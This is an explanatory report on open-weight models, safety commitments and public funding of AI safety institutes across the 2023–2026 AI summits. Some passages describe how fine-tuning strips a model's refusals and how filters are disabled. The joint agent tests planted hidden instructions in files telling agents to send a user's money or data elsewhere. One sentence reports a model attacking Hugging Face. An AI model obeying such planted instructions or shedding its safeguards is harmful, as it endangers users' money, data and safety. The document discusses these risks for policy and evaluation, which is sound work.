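# Open models and public funding of AI research and safety at the international AI summits, 2023 to 2026

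## What the summits are and what is at issue

The AI summits are international meetings where political leaders, officials, companies and researchers discuss how AI is developed and governed. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. A summit usually ends with a declaration, which has no legal force and which governments can choose whether to endorse. The Paris statement covers only civil uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits, according to its opening note, which is reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025).

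Governments have argued at these meetings over whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to download, how much public money should go into AI research and safety, and whether countries should share data and computing power. These questions are hard to separate because a country that cannot afford to train a large model has an interest in what others release, and a government that pays for training can require the developer to release the model.

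### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers use the model through an app or an API, which lets their software send requests to the model, and the developer can refuse a request, raise the price or close an account. Claude Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, led a widely used index of model performance in July 2026, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

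An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026. That day, the software developer Willison (2026) recorded in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the files take up 1.56 terabytes. Such a release can still carry conditions. Moonshot AI's licence requires a business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. When the company announced the model earlier that month, it disclosed neither the training data nor the training methods. Willison gave the company credit for consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source".

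Mittal (2026), in *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, notes that other developers market open-weight models as "open-source", and that the difference has legal consequences in the European Union, whose AI Act has exemptions for open-source models.

The best-known definition of open-source AI comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under version 1.0 of its AI definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Kimi K3's licence fails the first requirement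 because large hosting businesses must ask permission to use the model.

The data requirement is the contested part. A developer must share whatever training data the law allows it to share, but may describe the rest in detail instead of publishing it. Some critics say that releasing anything less than all the data compromises transparency and reproducibility. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that a stricter rule would make open-source AI a tiny niche by excluding it from fields such as medicine, where developers may be allowed to train on records but not to share them. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) distinguishes the two standards, reserving "fully open source" for systems released with their training data. The Open Source Initiative does not review individual models, so in practice the label often depends on the developer's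 own claim.

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released the model Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, the same week as Kimi K3. Its standard open-source licence permits commercial use, and outsiders can examine its training data, code and development process, according to CSCS (2026). In the same source, one of the project's leaders says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models", meaning those at or near the highest capability of their time. Kimi K3 does compete with them. A government that wants an open model in 2026 therefore often has to choose between knowing how the model was made and having the most capable one available.

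### The case for and against release

Anyone who has downloaded an open model can run it without further permission from the developer, as long as they follow the licence. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider, and a Basel news outlet runs it on local machines to prepare a newsletter. This saves users a lot of money, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, notes that users can also adapt open weights to minority languages or to specialised work such as medical note-taking. Safety researchers also have a reason to want weights released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that some research into how models work internally requires direct access to the parameters,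 which an API does not give.

The case against release rests on the same loss of control by the developer. Once people have copied the weights, nobody can recall them. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone with a stored copy can post it again. The developer also cannot see what users do with the model or make them install a correction.

Safeguards are also easier to remove. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate filters. A user who runs the model can switch off the filters, and can undo the trained refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary,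 harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safety training.

Closed models are not safe either. Users can get harmful answers from them with cleverly worded prompts, and thieves could steal their weights. The largest open models have some protection because few people own the hardware to run or retrain something the size of Kimi K3. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from these models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Smaller models lack this protection because they run on a personal device. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is ten times as effective as defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Filtering makes misuse harder but does not rule it out. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, users can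 undo any safeguard with enough data and fine-tuning.

Much of the disagreement is about what a release should be compared with. Supporters of release tend to focus on marginal risk, the harm that a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, any single release may add little risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up to a large total over successive releases, even if each looked acceptable at the time. Another reason for caution is that a developer cannot close a model once it is open, but can open a closed one later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that some models might enable acute misuse if released, while others might hinder open science or concentrate power if kept closed.

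A model's capability therefore matters a great deal, but it is easily overlooked in the debate. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. The cited passage applies only to models "not capable enough to be dangerous", and even for these it makes the answer depend on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate.

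### The forums and who sits in them

The host of each summit draws up the guest list. For Bletchley, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists some 40 companies and industry bodies alongside governments, universities, campaign groups and seven multilateral organisations. The list included both sides of the argument over open release, with Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed ones. Governments, the European Union and sometimes other international organisations sign the declaration. By the Australian Government's count, 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley.

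The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is newer and open to every government. The General Assembly established it by resolution, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The meeting's two chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, issued a non-binding summary that governments did not have to sign. A 40-member scientific panel reports to the Dialogue each year. The United Nations (2026) has set the next session for New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit.

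Governments also take up AI in bodies with other main purposes and at China's own annual conference. Membership limits what each forum can settle.

| Forum | Who sits in it | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Governments, companies, researchers, civil society and international bodies, at the host's invitation | Both take part |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU | United States only |
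| UN Global Dialogue | All governments, with companies, researchers and civil society | Open to both |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai | Chinese officials and companies, with foreign officials, companies and researchers as guests | China is host |
| BRICS | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates; some lists add Saudi Arabia | China only |
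| APEC | 21 Pacific economies, including Japan, South Korea, Russia and Australia, but not India or any EU country | Both are members |

The G7 can therefore adopt a text on open models without China's agreement, and BRICS can do so without that of the United States. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) needs both countries to agree. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) mentions that APEC took up digital policy and AI at a meeting on 23 July 2026.

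### What counts as public money

Hosts and their guests also use summits to announce funding, in several forms that differ in what they cost the taxpayer.

A grant is money that the state gives to a researcher or an organisation and does not expect back. Compute, the chips and data centres that models need, is support in kind. The state may own the machines, like the Alps supercomputer in Lugano on which the Apertus team trained its model, or it may pay part of someone else's bill. In India, according to Mittal, Sarvam AI trained two models on government-subsidised compute and released them at the New Delhi summit under an open-source licence. An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced models and does or funds research on their risks, so the state pays for staff and equipment every year. A guarantee is a promise by the state to cover part of the loss if a project fails. The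 state may never have to pay anything, and it hopes the promise will lead private investors to put in much more.

A headline total can add all of these together. For example, a host might announce "4.6 billion for AI", made up of 200 million in grants, 300 million worth of compute at commercial prices, 100 million for a safety institute over five years, and 4 billion that officials hope private lenders will invest because of a state guarantee. The state would then have promised 600 million in cash and kind, about 13 per cent of the headline, and part of that might come from previously announced budgets. To interpret any such figure, a reader needs to know who pays, over how many years, on what condition, and whether the money is new.

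Published funding totals can obscure who is providing the money. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports a $152 million award for a project to build open AI infrastructure for science, a figure that combines support from a public agency, the US National Science Foundation, and a chip company, NVIDIA. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put a "$200 billion boost" beside the declaration in its headline, but the declaration itself contains no sum of money. Private spending is far larger than most public programmes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion for 2024.

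Some proposals fit none of these forms. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay nothing until a developer met the standards, but unlike with a guarantee, it would then pay the full amount.

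### How to read a declaration

Summit declarations are short and officials negotiate them closely, so much of their meaning depends on small differences in wording. An invented example is "We commit to fund open datasets, where appropriate."

The verb in a summit declaration determines how much its signatories promise. If governments "commit" to something, they promise to act. No court will enforce the promise, but others can later check whether they kept it. If they "recognise the need to fund open datasets", they state a shared opinion and do not have to pay for anything. If they "take note of a proposal to fund open datasets", they acknowledge that the proposal exists. The UN General Assembly stated in 2001 that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval.

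A commitment with a strong verb can still require little if its object is vague or undemanding. "Fund open datasets" gives no amount, date or definition of "open", and "commit to discuss funding" would commit a government only to a conversation. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as published by the UK government, governments "resolve" to sustain a dialogue and continue research on the safety of frontier AI, but a government could do both without spending anything new.

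The New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), qualifies its reference to open-source AI with "where appropriate". This lets each signatory decide when the promise applies, so a government that never finds it appropriate has not broken the promise. The declaration also "takes note" of a voluntary charter on access to AI resources. Soft wording of this kind makes a text easier to sign, and the ministry lists 90 countries as endorsing the declaration, including the United States, China and Russia.

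## Bletchley and Seoul, 2023 to 2024, when open release was discussed as a risk

### What governments recorded at Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 does not mention open models. The word "open" occurs once in the text published by the UK government, where governments promise to contribute "in an open manner" to international discussions. The governments place a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier AI, and encourage them to be transparent about how they plan to measure, monitor and mitigate dangerous capabilities. These passages apply equally to Meta, which published the weights of its models, and OpenAI, which did not.

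Participants discussed open models in private. They met in eight roundtables on the first day, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the main points from each chair. The fullest passage on open models comes from the roundtable on unpredictable advances in AI, which Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired. The group accepted that open models help transparency and research, but warned that it is "impossible to withdraw an open access model with dangerous capabilities once released". It asked for further discussion to balance the risks and benefits. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, Zeng recalled how much his generation of computer scientists had gained from open-source software such as Linux, and doubted whether the same approach could continue with large AI models.

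Other roundtables said less about open models. The roundtable on international cooperation observed that open-source models "can quickly spread" between countries. The scientists' roundtable wanted to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and thought the size of a model mattered. The roundtable on national policy had open-source models on its agenda, but its summary contains no conclusion about them. The UK government's separate summaries of the second day's roundtables do not mention open models.

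After the summit, OpenUK (2023), a British open-source industry body, reposted a Politico newsletter that counted seven mentions of the subject in the first day's summaries. The count is correct but overstates the coverage, since two mentions are agenda items and three come from the same paragraph. The newsletter's interviews are more useful. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who attended several roundtables, reported "no real consensus". She compared the case for open source to letting anyone have a gun, but also thought a ban would hand all the power to the big companies. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said there should be "a very high bar" for restricting open source in any way.

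The UK government then summarised the whole meeting in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which lists eight topics for future summits under the heading "more ambitious policies". The sixth is open-source models. One sentence records a debate about them, noting that they might pose particular safety risks but might also promote innovation and transparency, including in safety techniques. The summary does not attribute either view to a person or country, and it makes no recommendation on open-source models.

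Another topic on the list would have mattered more for open models. Some participants suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, at least above a certain level of capability. A developer cannot recall published weights, so the test would have to be right before release.

The one practical agreement at Bletchley was a plan for governments to test the next generation of models before release, partly through the new AI safety institutes. Ten governments and the EU agreed to it with the leading companies on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Meta and the French company Mistral AI, both of which published open weights, among the participants. It does not list China, which had signed the declaration the day before.

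### The argument between companies, researchers and campaigners

Supporters of open release had organised before the summit. In October 2023, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually drew more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories included Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta; three people from Mistral AI; and France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, also signed.

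The signatories conceded that people can abuse open models and that careless developers can deploy them badly, but argued that the same is true of closed ones. In their view, letting more people inspect a technology has repeatedly made it safer. Independent researchers can find flaws that a company has missed or would prefer to keep quiet, and regulators can examine a system without relying on the developer's account of it. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. They acknowledged that they disagreed among themselves about how developers should manage and release open-source AI, and they did not ask governments to rule out all restrictions.

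LeCun was blunter, telling the Financial Times on 19 October 2023, "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," as quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, in this case by persuading governments to impose requirements that only the largest companies can meet. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he thought it "incredibly arrogant" of the leading companies to claim that only they could develop AI safely. He made a similar argument against Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, researchers who had warned about AI's dangers. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, his worst case was that regulating open research would leave a few companies in control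 of AI.

Meta had a commercial interest in this position, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in closed models, which they sold. These interests do not settle which side was right, and some of the people most worried about open release had nothing to sell. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, published during the summit, objected that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture and noted that even some of the big companies' challengers wanted government intervention.

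The people who wanted limits were mainly concerned about future models. At Bletchley, the roundtable on misuse judged that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it only "slightly easier" for unskilled people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons, but expected the danger to grow as models became more capable. The journalist Perrigo reports that LeCun's critics had the same concern, and that LeCun, who believed human-level AI was years away, called their fears "preposterous". Perrigo found this unconvincing because companies were about to train systems with 10 or 100 times more computing power, and a system does not need to be superintelligent to do harm.

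Critics also answered the argument from scrutiny, saying that public inspection can improve the next release of a model without making the last one safer. When researchers find a flaw in open-source software, most users want the correction and install it. Someone who has downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install a correction. Supporters of openness could reply that a closed model may have the same flaw without anyone outside the company knowing, and that the company may be slow to fix it.

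At an event held alongside the summit, Peter Cihon, a policy manager at the software platform GitHub, proposed a way to resolve the disagreement. He asked how much additional harm a model would make possible, and how much of that came from making it openly available. He supported regulating high-risk uses, whether the model was open or closed. This works well for a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can inspect, but it does little to stop an anonymous user who intends to break the law, which was the main concern of those worried about open release.

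Much of the disagreement was about timing. In 2023 there was little evidence that open models had caused serious harm, which made restrictions look premature. But if governments waited for clear evidence, dangerous weights might already be on thousands of computers by the time they acted.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced two government texts and a set of company promises. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement by ministers. China, which had signed at Bletchley, signed neither. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts.

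These texts do not mention open models either. The ministers came closest when they recognised their role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, a phrase wide enough to include open weights. They also committed to making AI resources easier to obtain for small companies, universities and individuals, while respecting intellectual property, but did not specify whether those resources included model weights. The leaders only "note" the company promises, which contain the most detailed rules from either summit.

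Sixteen organisations initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, from China. Zhipu joined even though the Chinese government signed neither of the Seoul texts. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

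The commitments are voluntary and apply only to frontier models. Before deploying one, a developer must assess its risks, taking into account foreseeable misuse and how well the safeguards work. It must also set thresholds at which it considers severe risks intolerable, and explain how it will keep the model below them. If it cannot, it must not deploy the model, and in the extreme case must not develop it. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, with input from its government where appropriate. Before the Paris summit in February 2025, it also had to publish a safety framework explaining all this.

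The same rules apply to open and closed models, but they are much harder to satisfy with an open one. Suppose a model can help someone make a biological weapon but has been trained to refuse. A company that keeps the weights private can count the refusals as a safeguard, watch for attempts to get around them, and shut the service down if they fail. If it publishes the weights, users can remove the refusals. An honest assessment before release would then have to consider the model without them, and might put the same model above the threshold. It would also have to allow for improvements that users make later, because the developer cannot reverse the release.

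The commitments do not spell this out. Their security provisions say that companies should protect "unreleased" weights from theft. There is no corresponding duty for published weights, and it is difficult to see what one could require. A signatory can publish weights and still keep its promise, but only if it withholds a model when it cannot show that the risk will stay acceptable when other people use it.

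### How signatories applied the commitments

Meta was the most prominent signatory that published its weights. Meta (2025) issued its framework a week before the Paris summit. It covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and sorts models into three levels of risk:

| Risk level | What the model would do | What Meta promised |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Make possible an attack scenario that could lead to catastrophe and would not occur without the model | Stop development if it cannot reduce the risk |
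| High | Give significant help towards such a scenario without making it possible | Keep the model inside a core research team and reduce the risk |
| Moderate | Give no significant additional help | Release the model, with safeguards that depend on the type of release |

In one scenario, a small group with limited skills carries out complex biological laboratory work. Meta promised to test models under conditions that reflect its release plans, including the tools an attacker might add. This provides part of the assessment that an open release needs. Meta also conceded that no definitive numerical measure of "significant" help yet existed, so its senior managers make the final judgement.

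Meta's test applies the marginal-risk argument by comparing the help a model gives with the help available from existing resources, including existing AI models. This makes the test easier to pass over time. If another company has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta's own model adds little and may qualify for release.

Even so, the framework changed Meta's public position. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta called open-sourcing AI "not optional" and essential to American leadership, but it now also accepted that some models should stay closed. The Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for regulation, welcomed this as "a refreshing concession", but noted that Meta had already promised as much in Seoul. It also criticised the framework for covering only misuse and not harm that AI agents might cause on their own.

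Other publishers of open weights were slower to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list from a non-profit that evaluates models, names six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. All except Inflection are known for open-weight models. The list does not give their reasons, and some have worked on the subject since. Zhipu staff, for example, contributed to the 2026 risk framework by Tse and colleagues.

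In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a break with its earlier strategy. Meta released weights again on 15 October, announcing them in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It gave this version additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and reported that the model met the release thresholds of its current framework. Meta made that judgement itself, and had not yet published the full evaluation report when it released the weights.

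### American, European and UN policy in 2024

While companies wrote their frameworks, the US government considered whether to restrict open weights by law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had instructed the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the question. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) opened the consultation in February 2024 with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). "Dual-use foundation models" are large general-purpose models that could also pose serious security risks. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, responded with a joint letter urging the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

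NTIA published its report on 30 July. The agency considered three options: restricting the weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, or accepting and promoting openness. It chose the second, and advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if particular risks appeared. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024) welcomed the report for recognising the benefits of open models for competition, research and public safety.

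NTIA concluded that the evidence could neither justify restrictions nor show that they would never be appropriate, which is not a finding that open weights are safe. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency also admitted that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models. The recommendation depends heavily on monitoring, because the government cannot know when the advice has gone out of date unless it gathers the evidence. Capabilities were changing fast, and less than six months after the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model.

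The European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, instead exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some obligations. They do not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators and provide to businesses that build on their models. To qualify, they must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

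The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, though the developer can contest this. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, whether or not they publish the weights. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, took almost four times that much computation to train. The exemption could therefore cover a small university model but not the most capable open models. The law does not prohibit anyone from publishing a frontier model's weights, but it makes the developer responsible for risks that will be hard to control once the weights are public.

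Computation is a convenient threshold because a developer can calculate it before release. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation.

At the United Nations, governments discussed open models as a matter of development. They adopted the Global Digital Compact in New York on 22 September 2024, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The compact includes "open artificial intelligence models" among digital public goods, along with open-source software and open data, provided that they respect privacy and applicable law and do no harm. Governments committed to developing and sharing safe and secure open models that benefit society, a commitment that neither Bletchley nor Seoul had produced.

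The compact also links openness to the needs of developing countries. Governments agreed to help these countries build skills and computing capacity, and to support better datasets, affordable compute and AI suited to local languages. They asked the UN Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary funding for this capacity building, but did not name a sum. They also decided to set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

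## Public money for safety research since Bletchley

### The institutes and their budgets

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The British institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The American one became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Other governments followed over the next 15 months.

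| Body | Start | Home | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Science ministry | Tests models before release, does research and funds outside researchers |
| US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | November 2023 | NIST | Arranges voluntary tests with developers and writes guidelines |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
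| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Develops test methods and guidance |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Does research and tests models, often in several languages |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation ministry | Funds and coordinates research |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Tests models and does research |
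| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | A network of research bodies under the IndiaAI Mission | Funds tools for Indian conditions |

Their budgets differ greatly. The British science ministry allotted its institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). The ministry says this is enough to maintain current operations, but it is a cash cut of 9 per cent after the first year, and inflation will further reduce the budget's real value.

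The American centre receives much less. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it got $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. As quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, Congress gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre, so the centre had no guaranteed minimum.

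The White House has asked Congress to raise the centre's budget to $27 million in fiscal year 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Republican congressman Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill that would give the centre a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year, but he thinks it needs closer to $100 million. At a hearing in July 2026, he cited OpenAI's disclosure, made that week, that one of its models had attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre could use more money, because the people who can test these models earn far more in industry.

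### What changed with the new names

Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test models before release, and five months later it launched its largest grant programme, which funds research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

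The American change went further. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But it would also look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, assess the state of international competition, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

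Not all of the centre's budget can count as safety research. By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre. Three were spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad and tracking competition with China. The other two were secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. The proposed increase of about $16 million would not all count as safety research either. About $11 million would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems, including their vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would go to publishing evaluations of frontier models and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

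### The international network and its joint tests

The institutes formed a network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit. The founding statement by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

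Members have published the results of three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025 the members tested safeguards in ten languages and ran a cybersecurity exercise. The full report on the language tests, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), includes separate analyses for languages such as Cantonese, Farsi and Kiswahili. In July 2025 the members tested agents, which use a model to plan a task and carry it out with software tools.

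The July test covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An agent received a task and a set of simulated tools. Sometimes the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In other cases the request was harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to someone else. Two other models judged everything the agent had done, and human reviewers checked their verdicts.

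According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents' best pass rates in any language were about 57 per cent for the closed model and 35 per cent for the open-weight one, compared with about 99 per cent in the earlier test of ordinary conversation. But the pass rate measures competence as well as safety, since an agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use a tool. The gap between the two models is weak evidence about the effect of openness, because the open model was also smaller and officially supported only three of the nine languages.

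The participants were more interested in the test methods than in the scores. The two judging models disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. Governments therefore cannot yet save money by leaving the reviewing to models. In the cybersecurity part, which used only open models, faults in the test environment affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may have understated the models' abilities.

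Members had different roles. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found from the published records that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. The records do not show whether either country wanted to. The judging models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so speakers of those languages, who were best placed to notice the errors, had little control over the tools.

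The United States did not take part in the July 2025 test, and Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise by the network. Smaller groups have continued joint testing. The Singaporean and Korean institutes followed up with *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which covers 12 routine office and web tasks.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They have since concentrated on common evaluation methods. By February 2026 they had agreed that evaluators should state their objectives in advance and make their results repeatable, but had not agreed on how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, according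 to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It still has all ten members, including the United States.

### The Alignment Project

The British institute's Alignment Project is an example of several governments funding research together. Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the project covers research on how to stop a system from carrying out dangerous actions even if it attempts them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

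The institute launched the fund in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and the UK government advertised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Even the initial sum was large for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had spent about $12 million on it the year before.

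At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Britain announced another £12 million, for a total of £27 million. The public funders include British research agencies and the Canadian and Australian institutes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute, along with several philanthropic and investment funds. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That announcement doesn't list the other funders' amounts, so the taxpayers' share is unknown.

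The money comes from more than one account. Amii (2026), a research institute in Alberta, reported that two of its projects received their grants from the Canadian institute's own research programme, so Canada can take part in an international competition while paying researchers at home.

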